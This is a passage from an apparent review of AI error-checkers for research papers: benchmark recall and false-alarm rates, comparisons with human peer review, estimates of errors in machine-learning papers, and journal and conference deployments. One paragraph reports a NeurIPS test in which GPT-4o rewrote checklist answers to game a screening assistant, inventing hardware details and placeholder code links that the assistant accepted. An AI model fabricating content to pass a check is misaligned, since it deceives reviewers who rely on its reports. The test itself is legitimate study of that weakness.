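| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 13% | 4% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 80% | 91% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 79% | 84% | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 58% | 58% | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 42% | 42% | 29% | 34% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 91% | 87% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 91% | 71% | 77% |
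| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 53% | not tested | 41% | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 7% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The best result for numerical errors was 91.1% (41 of 45) in both fields. With so few errors, the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way, so small differences between the leading systems could be due to chance. Citation errors were much harder to find. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical did better because it downloads and reads the cited papers.

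### Models, prompts and code

The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same short prompt, the best and worst models were 49 percentage points apart in astrophysics and 53 points apart in machine learning. A claim that AI finds a certain share of errors therefore means little unless it names the model.

The prompt mattered almost as much. Claude Code used the same underlying model and tools in both of its rows, but the long prompt (6,000 words) raised its total by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each. It produced most of the gain: 24 of the 32 points in astrophysics and 32 of the 39 in machine learning. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which GPT-4 found flaws in 13 papers more reliably when the prompt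 asked for errors than when it asked for a review. In the study of flawed figures, however, a general instruction to look for contradictions made no clear difference.

Running code helped find errors in astrophysics papers. With the long prompt, Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors and 71% of the mathematical errors, while a single call to the same model without tools found 79% and 55%. In machine learning papers, neither difference was clear, possibly because those papers contain fewer equations and calculations to check. With the short prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the single call.

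Detection depends heavily on the size of an error, which averages don't show. GPT-5.5 with the short prompt found every blatant numerical error in both fields but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. Some contradictions in words were also hard to detect. The "clear" general errors included broken cross-references, references to evidence that doesn't exist, and methods that disagree with the results. Excluding the two weakest systems, models found an average of 41% of these errors in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning.

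Two good checkers may find different errors. For numerical errors in astrophysics, whether Skepthical missed an error was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code with the long prompt missed it. Combining their flags would therefore have caught about 98% of the 45 errors, but the user would have had to deal with false alarms from both.

### What counts as a false alarm

Zubeldia and colleagues define a system's false-positive rate as the share of its flags on the clean copies that the judges consider clearly false. Unlike the false-alarm rate *f* in the formula for precision, this rate is roughly one minus precision. If 5% of flags are clearly false, up to 95% are correct.

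Most systems had low rates of false flags. Among those that found many errors, Skepthical had the lowest rates, with 2.8% of its 106 flags false in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 in machine learning. That is three or four false flags in 15 papers. Every system except the two small downloadable models stayed below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, the three models with the long prompt had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%.

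Someone who has to read every flag would probably find more of them useless than these rates suggest. Before any judging, a language model selected only the clear claims of error from each review, and flags that the judges called ambiguous don't count as false. The judges who assessed general flags also often disagreed with each other, and nobody compared their verdicts with a person's.

The share of flags that are false can also mislead when the total number of flags changes. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, nine of them false. The false share rose from 9% to 13% even though there were fewer false flags. The number of false flags per paper is more useful for someone planning their time.

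The medium-length prompt shows what better detection can cost. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Prompt | Numerical errors found, astrophysics | Numerical errors found, machine learning | Flags judged false, astrophysics | Flags judged false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (27 words) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Medium (471 words) | 88.9% | 95.6% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| Long (5,946 words) | 79.5% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |

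The medium prompt found the most numerical errors in both fields, but about one flag in five or six was a false alarm. Most of the extra false alarms in astrophysics concerned mathematics.

Overall, mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. False mathematical flags made up half of all false alarms. However, Skepthical's own mathematics module judged these flags, and it is a weak reference. In the astrophysics test, Skepthical's reviews identified 31 injected mathematical errors, but the module accounted for only seven of them, so some of the flags it rejected may have been correct.

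The benchmark covers 30 papers of at most 20 pages from two fields, so its detection rates may not hold for a long medical report or a thesis. Its designers also built Skepthical, one of the systems tested. They took precautions, such as freezing Skepthical the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, and they report results that don't favour it. With the medium prompt, for example, GPT-5.5 on its own found 69% of all errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, which is not clearly different from Skepthical's 71% and 77%.

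### Google's Deep Review

Google released a public checker, Deep Review, in October 2026. According to *No. 030* (Torres, 2026), it checks for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims, and anyone can have two papers a week reviewed for free. Google had already tested an earlier version on more than 15,000 conference submissions.

That earlier version found 26 of the 29 known errors (89.7%) in mathematical proofs from 26 papers, while a single prompt to Google's Gemini model found 16 (55.2%). With so few errors in the set, the earlier version's exact rate is uncertain (95% interval roughly 74% to 96%), but its advantage over a single prompt is probably real.

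The result measures only recall, and some users in the trial reported that the tool had challenged correct proofs. These reports are consistent with the high share of false mathematical flags in the Skepthical benchmark. An author may need hours to confirm that a difficult proof was correct despite such a flag. In an independent assessment, *A review of Google's AI paper checker*, Byrnes (2026) called Deep Review "impressive, flawed, and historic".

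### Comparisons with human reviewers

A detection rate of 80% is easier to interpret alongside the share of errors that people find. The usual comparison is a 2008 experiment in which 607 peer reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials. Without telling the reviewers, the researchers had added methodological errors to the papers, such as a flawed procedure for randomly assigning patients to groups. On average, the reviewers found about 27% of the errors.

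*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) describes how a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same task to 15 language models in October 2026. One set of manuscripts came from the 2008 experiment. The models could have seen those in training, so the team added a second set of randomised trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored every review against a fixed answer key without being told which system had written the review.

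Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the models found between 53% and 96% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and found 99% of the errors in the newer trials, so memory of the old manuscripts can't explain its success. A review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

Even the weakest model found almost twice as many errors as the human reviewers, and differences in method are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Both judges and the winning model come from Anthropic, which could have biased the results in that model's favour. Zubeldia and colleagues tested their judges for this bias and found no sign of it, and a fixed answer key limits how much bias is possible. A more important limit is that detection rates don't include false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would also find every error. The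 errors also concern how researchers ran a trial, so the result doesn't show how well the models detect two numbers that contradict each other.

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Each flaw was specific to the article's field, whereas the clinical-trial study used the same 14 types of error throughout. This difference may explain part of the gap, and the choice of models and prompts may also contribute.

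Hamroun also had the models review the unaltered articles. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (76%), with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. He treats this as a sign of low specificity, since the articles had already passed review at demanding journals. This is a fair criticism of the models' verdicts, which differ so much that they can hardly all be right. The recommendations are weaker evidence of false alarms, because a published article can still contain errors and a recommendation doesn't identify any particular one.

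Ratings of whole reviews can't replace a test with known errors, because a review can be clear, thorough and useful to an editor and still miss a wrong number in the abstract. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than human ones on every measure they could construct, even when the human reviewers were well-paid experts. They also cite two smaller comparisons that reached opposite conclusions.

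### Testing a checker on one's own papers

Published error-detection rates vary so much with the model, the prompt and the kind of error that they poorly predict how a checker will perform on a particular researcher's papers. A small test on those papers takes perhaps a day, and the researcher is well placed to run it because they can judge fastest whether a flag is correct.

1. Run the checker on a finished paper and check every flag by hand. This gives its precision on real material and shows how long the flags take to check. Correct any real errors, and use the corrected paper as the clean copy.
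2. Make several altered copies with one or two errors in each. Choose the kinds of error that would matter most, include some subtle ones, and confirm that each contradicts something else in the paper.
3. Run the checker on these copies with the model, prompt and file format intended for everyday use. Repeat each run a few times, because a language model may give different answers.
4. Count an error as found only if the flag names the numbers or statements that conflict. A general complaint about the right table is not enough.
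5. If possible, repeat the test on an old draft in which a co-author or reviewer found mistakes. These are documented errors, and they may be more typical of the author than invented ones.

In the invented paper about annotators, each of the four errors could serve as an injected one:

| Clean copy | Altered copy | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 58 annotators in the abstract | 60 annotators | Add the two group sizes |
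| Mean confidence of 5.18 | 5.19 | Work out which means are possible for 28 people |
| t(56) = 2.20, p = .03 | p = .01 | Recalculate the p-value |
| Accuracy of 82.5% | 86% | Recalculate it from sensitivity, specificity and the image counts |

A checker that finds only the first of these can still be useful alongside statcheck, GRIM and mlscorecheck, which cover the other three.

A test with 20 injected errors gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the checker finds 16 of them, the measured recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Such a test can identify a checker that misses most errors, but it can't reliably show which of two good checkers is better. Precision will be lower on a corrected paper than on a first draft, because fewer real errors remain.

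The result applies only to the set-up tested. Companies replace their models every few months, and in the Skepthical benchmark, changing only the prompt shifted the detection rate by more than 30 points. Keeping the altered copies and the answer key makes it easy to repeat the test after each change.

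## Estimating error rates in machine-learning papers

In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues published the main estimate of how many mistakes machine-learning papers contain. Their checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The papers spanned eight years and came from two conferences and one journal, and some of the mistakes were as small as a reference to the wrong figure. A Chinese news article by 程 (2026) later overstated the findings in its headline, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (roughly, "AI checks 100 years of papers! 99.2% of top journals have problems").

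### How the checker worked

Bianchi and colleagues drew random samples from ICLR, from NeurIPS (another leading machine-learning conference) and from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). All three publish single-column papers, which convert to text more reliably than two-column ones. Each paper went through four steps, at a total cost of less than $0.50:

1. GPT-5 read the paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, faulty derivations and claims that contradict the results. Its instructions told it to ignore novelty, experimental design and writing quality.
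2. GPT-5 then checked each listed mistake and removed the ones it considered false. It marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result, alter the interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader.
3. The smaller GPT-5 mini sorted the remaining mistakes into four types: tables and figures, mathematics, cross-references, and text.
4. GPT-5 suggested a correction where it could.

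The second step can remove false flags but can't find errors that the first step missed. Since both steps use the same model, a misconception that produces a false flag in the first step may also lead the second step to keep it.

| Venue | Papers | Flags per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive flag | Flags per paper, first and last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 (2018), 5.2 (2025) |
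| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 (2021), 5.9 (2025) |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 (2022–23), 5.5 (2025) |

TMLR has the highest average partly because its sample contains no papers from before 2022. In 2025 the highest average was at NeurIPS.

### Two of the mistakes

One of the inconsistencies the checker flagged was in an ICLR 2022 paper on robot simulation. According to page 5, the researchers ran 500 optimisation steps from each starting point, but a table on page 10 gives 1,000. Both the checker and the human reviewer rated this as minor, although someone trying to repeat the experiment wouldn't know which number to use.

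The checker also flagged a proof in an ICLR 2021 paper on graph neural networks, which process sets of linked nodes. The theorem stated that, under certain conditions, two different graphs always produce different outputs. The flagged step matched the nodes of two graphs one by one, but the output depends only on the pooled collection of node values, so equal outputs don't imply that the nodes match.

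The human reviewer then showed with a counterexample that the theorem itself was false. Two graphs each have two unlinked nodes, with starting values of 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. The network's single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The output pools the values from before and after the swap, which are 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs, so the network gives the same output for two different graphs.

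The checker had to follow a proof in that paper and find a gap in it, since no two numbers were inconsistent. This is much harder than comparing page 5 with page 10. Both kinds of mistake count equally toward the average of 4.66.

### From flags to errors per paper

A flag count includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed errors. With the measured precision of 83.2% and recall of 60.0%, this gives

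$$4.66 \times \frac{0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5 \text{ errors per paper}$$

This estimate is rough, partly because precision was measured only on papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, about 27% of the total. If only 60% of the flags in the other 73% of papers were correct, the estimate would fall to about 5.2 errors per paper.

The recall figure is uncertain too. Treating the 90 injected errors as independent tests gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, which puts the estimate between 5.5 and 7.8. The true uncertainty is larger because all 90 errors were in five papers. If real errors are harder to find than injected ones, the true number is higher than estimated.

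The people who judged the flags had also built the checker, and they could read its reasoning. Fluent but wrong explanations may have persuaded them in some cases, although they rejected 53 of the 316 flags.

Judgments of severity were less certain. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. Reviewers also disagreed with each other about severity. Bianchi and colleagues therefore advise caution about the exact numbers of substantive mistakes, which also applies to the percentages in the table above.

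The number of errors reported also depends on the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, tested several models on 200 mathematics preprints. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the others reported between two and seven. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three older models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and the choice of model affected the answers much more than the choice of journal did. A manual check of some of the claimed errors found a mixture of false, trivial and plausible ones. Because some models report errors in nearly every paper, the 99.2% figure is hard to interpret without the human validation.

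### How many flags concern disagreeing numbers

The breakdown by type shows that tables and figures account for little of the count. The flags per paper in this table are the overall average multiplied by each type's share. Recall was measured on the 90 injected errors.

| Type of mistake | Share of flags | Flags per paper | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0% | 2.52 | 66.7% |
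| Text | 31.4% | 1.46 | 55.9% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 0.43 | 61.9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 0.25 | 53.8% |

The checker raised 0.43 table or figure flags per paper. Correcting for its overall precision and its recall on table and figure errors gives an estimate of about 0.6 such errors per paper.

This count of disagreeing numbers is only approximate. When a mistake fitted several types, the checker assigned it to tables and figures first, so a mismatch between a table and the text is counted there. But that type also includes wrong captions, which may not involve numbers, and it probably leaves out numbers in the abstract that contradict a sentence in the body, which would count as text mistakes. Even if a third of the text flags were of this kind, disagreeing numbers would make up only about a fifth of all flags.

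Tables can also contain errors that an internal-consistency check will miss, such as a miscopied number that appears only once and that nothing else in the paper depends on. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) used an AI agent to regenerate tables in software-engineering papers from the researchers' code and data. It found 20 mismatches in 13 papers (57% of those studied). Five came from copying numbers incorrectly and four from wrong rounding. The papers' authors confirmed 14 of the 16 mismatches reported to them.

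### Whether the mathematics flags are right

Mathematics accounts for 54% of the flags, so the overall estimate depends heavily on how reliable those flags are. Of the 316 validated flags, 83.2% were correct. If mathematics had the same share of these, at least 69% of the mathematics flags must have been correct, even if every incorrect flag concerned mathematics. In the Skepthical benchmark, by contrast, the judges rejected 67% of the stronger systems' mathematics flags on machine-learning papers.

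Part of this gap may come from the unreliable module that judged the Skepthical flags. The second GPT-5 pass may also have removed weak objections, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation. If only a third of Bianchi and colleagues' mathematics flags were correct and all their other flags were correct, the checker would have found about 3.0 real mistakes per paper instead of 3.9.

Another test, in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), used mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight attempts per paper, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, both with a plain prompt and a more elaborate method. It also raised several flags per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may have been correct.

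Many false mathematics flags occur because the model reads a damaged copy of the formula. Bianchi and colleagues describe a paper with an error bound that correctly shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The text conversion dropped the square root, and the checker objected to the resulting 1/n. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a similar case in which the conversion lost a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. A person checking a mathematics flag should therefore compare the formula with the PDF before trying to follow the argument.

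### Why the count rose over time

The rise from 3.8 to 5.9 flags per paper at NeurIPS is too large to be chance. The standard error of 0.04 across 2,500 papers implies that individual papers vary by about two flags around the average, so an average of 100 papers, the yearly sample at NeurIPS, is accurate to about 0.4 flags either way. The rise at ICLR is also too large to be chance, but the smaller rise at TMLR might be chance.

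Longer files probably explain part of the NeurIPS increase. NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main PDF only in 2024–2025, so the later papers had more pages to check. ICLR papers have generally had appendices in the same file throughout, and the ICLR count rose by 27% in seven years, compared with 55% in four years at NeurIPS.

To remove the effect of longer appendices, Bianchi and colleagues reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The average number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive flag still rose, so longer appendices can't explain the whole increase at NeurIPS. They report no such control for ICLR, where longer appendices may explain the increase.

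Ten pages in 2025 may also contain more material than ten pages in 2021. A paper with twice as many formulas and table cells has twice as many places for a mistake, even if its authors are just as careful. The mix of subjects may have changed too, and the study didn't compare papers on the same topic across years. A shift towards topics with longer proofs or larger tables could raise the count on its own.

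The checker may also perform differently on papers from different years, but Bianchi and colleagues measured its precision and recall only once for the whole period. GPT-5 may have been more familiar with the notation and datasets of older papers, and would then have raised fewer false alarms about them. Recall could be compared across years by injecting the same kinds of error into papers from each year, and precision by checking a sample of flags from each year.

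Authors may really have become less careful as deadline pressure and the growth of the field took their toll, as Bianchi and colleagues suspect. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS accepted about 4,500 papers in 2024, up from fewer than 100 in 1987. AI writing tools could also have introduced mistakes. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences and found that untraceable citations had begun to appear regularly, in up to 6% of papers at some venues. It could not prove that language models had invented them. AI writing tools also can't explain the part of the ICLR rise that came before they were widely available.

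The trend may since have reversed, at least in mathematics. Proofs and Prompts describes a search for counterexamples in which the share of preprints with a major error fell from about 6% before August 2026 to 1.5% in August and September, while the share with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%. Many authors had probably already run an AI check and corrected the errors it found. But more of the recent papers were partly AI-generated, and errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to detect. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the later group contained only 137 papers, two of them with a major error.

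### The manual study of 49 papers

Before language models, the best-known estimate of error rates in machine-learning papers came from Shepperd and colleagues, who studied papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They used DConfusion to reconstruct each classifier's confusion matrix, which counts the positive and negative cases the classifier got right and wrong. They then checked whether the reported scores were consistent with that matrix and the dataset.

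Of the 2,456 results, 262 (10.7%) were inconsistent. Excluding untestable results raises the rate to about 15%. Sixteen of the 49 papers contained an inconsistent result. Seven papers reported many significance tests without correcting for their number, which is a statistical mistake but not an internal inconsistency. One paper had both problems, so 22 papers (45%) had at least one error.

Three papers contained about four-fifths of the inconsistencies. *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction* (2019), which supplied the data, found 165 in one paper and 30 and 19 in the other two. The share of papers affected is therefore more informative than the share of results affected. The review also found that papers from publishers listed as suspected predatory outlets were about as likely to contain inconsistencies as other papers.

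Some of the 262 may be false alarms caused by averaging over folds. Rounding is a less likely cause, because Shepperd and colleagues allowed recalculated scores to differ by 0.05, five times the program's original allowance. The 45% comes from a convenience sample in one small field and may not apply elsewhere. The statcheck audit of psychology found a similar rate, with at least one inconsistency in half of the articles, but the two studies tested different kinds of numbers.

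Shepperd and colleagues could not test any results from 14 papers. They write that 22 of the other 35 contained errors, but their table gives 19, because three of the 22 belong to the untestable group. They also give the number of untestable results as 823 in one place and 715 in another. *To Err Is Human* has a similar slip in its abstract, which says the checker can correctly fix 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but that is the share of its 207 suggested fixes that were correct. The reviewers had considered 240 mistakes, so the checker correctly fixed 157 of 240, or 65%.

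Bianchi and colleagues also cite a parallel study by Rohaid Ali and Fatima Mirza, who used language models to look for mathematical errors in 120 neurosurgery papers. They list it as a manuscript in preparation and give no results, so it can't yet show whether surgery papers have similar error rates.

### Estimates with newer models

No one seems to have rerun the same pipeline with a newer model. The closest study is *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues. Their program, AuditOwl, compares papers with their code. Of 100 randomly sampled empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025, 87 had code that the program could retrieve. It flagged 609 discrepancies in those 87, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity.

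Eleven researchers judged 120 of these findings and considered 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. This is better than the GPT-5 checker's 83.2% precision, but the tasks differ. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between the described method and the code, which a reviewer can often confirm by opening a file. The figure of seven discrepancies per paper is therefore not an updated estimate of the earlier figure of 4.66 flags.

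A newer model would probably flag more errors in the same papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best models' recall in tests on policy-evaluation papers rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. If a new model found 90% of the errors in Bianchi and colleagues' sample, at the same precision, the average would rise from 4.66 flags per paper to about 7.0. Anyone comparing error rates in papers from 2025 and 2027 would need to run the same checker on both.

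People still need to check the flags that newer models produce. In November 2026, Casey Handmer published a list of 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in astrophysics papers. The accompanying post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of these were only screened for problems such as plagiarism and retractions. The 872 flags came from detailed checks of 659 papers. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few entries on papers he knew. The first was about a claim that a set of simulations matched observations, which Torrey considered perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. A few entries can't establish the precision of the whole list, and without a larger human check, the number of real errors among the 872 flags is unknown.

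## Using the checks in journals and conferences

When a check flags a possible inconsistency, someone has to confirm it, find out which number is wrong and correct the text. This is easier at some stages of publication than at others.

If the authors run statcheck on the invented paper before submitting it, they can look up the flagged p-value in their own analysis, see that t = 2.20 gave p = .03, and change one digit. A reviewer with the same flag can see the mismatch but has to ask the authors what caused it. After publication, a reader has to contact the authors or the journal, and the journal may have to print a correction.

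| | Before submission | During review | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the flag | The authors | Reviewers, editors and usually the authors | Anyone, if the flag is public |
| Who confirms it | The authors, from their own files | Reviewers or staff, from the paper | Readers, the authors or an editor |
| How authors can answer | They correct the draft or ignore the flag | In a reply or a revised version | In a public comment or a letter to the journal |
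| What can happen to the paper | A silent fix | A fix, or a lower chance of acceptance | A correction notice, or a flag that nobody resolves |

### Before submission

For its 2024 conference, NeurIPS offered authors a language model that compared their papers with their answers to a 15-question checklist, which covers matters such as experiments, data and computing resources (NeurIPS, 2024). Only the authors saw the feedback. They submitted 234 papers to the model, and more than 70% of those who answered a survey found it useful. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 said the model was too strict.

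The organisers also tested whether authors could cheat if the conference used the assistant to screen submissions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the checklist answers in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the paper. After three rounds, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new answers described hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a placeholder address for the code, and the assistant accepted them. Consistency checks have a similar weakness, because an author can remove a statcheck warning by changing whichever number is easiest to change. An author who uses the checker privately has little reason to do this.

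Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), the early version of Deep Review, also reported only to authors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes trials at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. At ICML, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. However, only 64.8% of ICML respondents and 55.8% of STOC respondents rated the feedback as mostly or entirely factual, so many authors evidently had to sort real problems from unfounded ones.

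These percentages come from authors who chose to answer, and some of the published figures conflict. The paper reports that 90.7% of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but the conference's own account, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3%.

NeurIPS adopted Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) for its 2026 submissions. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe the policy in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. Authors could have each paper checked once before the deadline, and reviewers and organisers could not see the result. Deisenroth and colleagues warn that the tool may flag correct statements, and the policy makes authors responsible for verifying its feedback.

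Even when most flags are right, there can be a lot of them. In a test of another checker, *PaperDoctor* (2026), 25 graduate students judged every issue it raised in 30 unsubmitted papers. There were 1,299 issues, an average of 43 per paper, and the students accepted most of them as real. They agreed more often with the issues the program had marked as errors than with its warnings.

### During review

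The best evidence that checking during review reduces errors in published papers comes from a study of statcheck, *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024). It compared two journals that had introduced statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two matched journals that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change. Inconsistencies and decision errors both fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

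Comparing changes over time removes any constant difference between the journals. The control journals also account for trends across psychology, such as authors discovering statcheck for themselves. But journals chose whether to use statcheck rather than being assigned at random. Editors who adopt it may tighten other reporting rules at the same time, or attract more careful authors, and these effects are hard to separate with only two such journals. Nuijten and Wicherts therefore call their evidence preliminary.

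A result stops counting as inconsistent when its numbers agree, even if the author made them agree by changing a number that was correct. A drop in inconsistencies therefore probably means fewer reporting errors, but it doesn't show how many corrections were right.

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tried a broader check for its 2026 meeting by giving every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. The model could run Python to test calculations, and a later step checked its draft review for unsupported claims. The system found 64% of 783 errors that the team had inserted into older papers, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

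Authors, reviewers and organisers returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating a human or an AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for making technical errors of their own (by 0.22). In written comments, respondents complained that the AI had misread tables and equations and that its reviews were too long. Among reviewers and organisers, 47% thought the AI had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, while 49% thought it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages are a rough guide.

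For its 2027 meeting, AAAI shows the AI review to the assigned reviewers only after they have submitted their own. This should keep the AI's flags from influencing their first judgement. Authors can respond to the AI review only if their paper passes the first round. Senior committee members make the first-round decisions with the AI review available, so a false flag could still contribute to a rejection before the authors have seen the flag. AAAI limits this risk by leaving every decision to people and giving the AI review no formal role.

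Other organisers leave it to reviewers to use an assistant. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a support tool that reviewers of language-technology papers have been encouraged to try since March 2026. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment in which consenting reviewers work without a language model, with free use of one, or with one and structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The experiment could give firmer evidence than the comparison of psychology journals, but it measures the quality of reviews, not errors in published papers.

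### After publication

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University and co-author of the large statcheck audit, ran the program on more than 50,000 published psychology papers. He posted a report on each paper to PubPeer, even when statcheck found nothing wrong, and the authors received an email. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer* entries describes the reactions.

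The psychologist Dorothy Bishop was irritated when she received an email saying that someone had discussed her paper on PubPeer and then found that the comment reported no errors. Statcheck reported two incorrect results in another of her papers. Bishop found a missing degree of freedom that needed correcting, but the p-values appeared to be accurate. She said she would accept automated posts if they were right 99% of the time, but would be "really unhappy" at 90%, because so many people would spend time checking their papers for nothing.

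In its letter *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that authors could comment only after the report was public, when their reputation had already been damaged. The society also demanded the removal of false alarms.

In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Hartgerink (2016) replied that authors were notified, could comment, and were best able to check flagged results against their data. One team had found wrong degrees of freedom and a typing error this way, and one of its members called the report a "great service". Hartgerink also acknowledged mistakes in the program. An early version had misread one kind of t-test as a χ² test in 151 of 50,845 papers, and he was rescanning the articles to post corrected reports. He also defended posting reports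 on papers with no flagged errors, because public review usually records only criticism.

The best-known attack on such criticism is the phrase "methodological terrorism", from a draft column by Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science. According to Discover's *Terrorist Fiske Jab on Destructo Criticism*, she was writing about bloggers and other online critics, whom she accused of attacking individuals and their careers. A post on R-bloggers instead presents the phrase as a response to the PubPeer reports. Neuroskeptic (2019) notes in *Terrorist Fiske Jab” Revisited* that the published version was milder.

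The charge fits the statcheck reports poorly, because Hartgerink applied the same test to every paper and singled nobody out. The German society's complaint about timing is harder to answer, because a few weeks' private notice would have let authors find false alarms before the reports appeared. Hartgerink could still have published the reports afterwards, so that authors couldn't simply ignore a correct flag. A Retraction Watch reader also suggested checking 1,000 articles first, fixing the bugs that came up, and then quadrupling the batch size each time.

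Two later projects use language models to check published papers. The Black Spatula Project is named after a study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that a calculation error in the study made exposure to one chemical appear to exceed the safe limit, when it was actually ten times lower than the limit. The project had analysed around 500 papers by the time the article was published. The other project, YesNoError, is linked to a cryptocurrency.

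Checking a paper with Black Spatula or YesNoError cost between 15 cents and a few dollars, depending on the paper's length and the prompts, according to the Nature report quoted in lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors*. About 10% of Black Spatula's flags were wrong, the rate Bishop had said would make her unhappy. YesNoError had measured false positives on only about 100 mathematical errors, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025). These figures date from early 2025 and older models. False-alarm rates for newer models still vary widely with the prompt and the field.

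### False accusations and neutral wording

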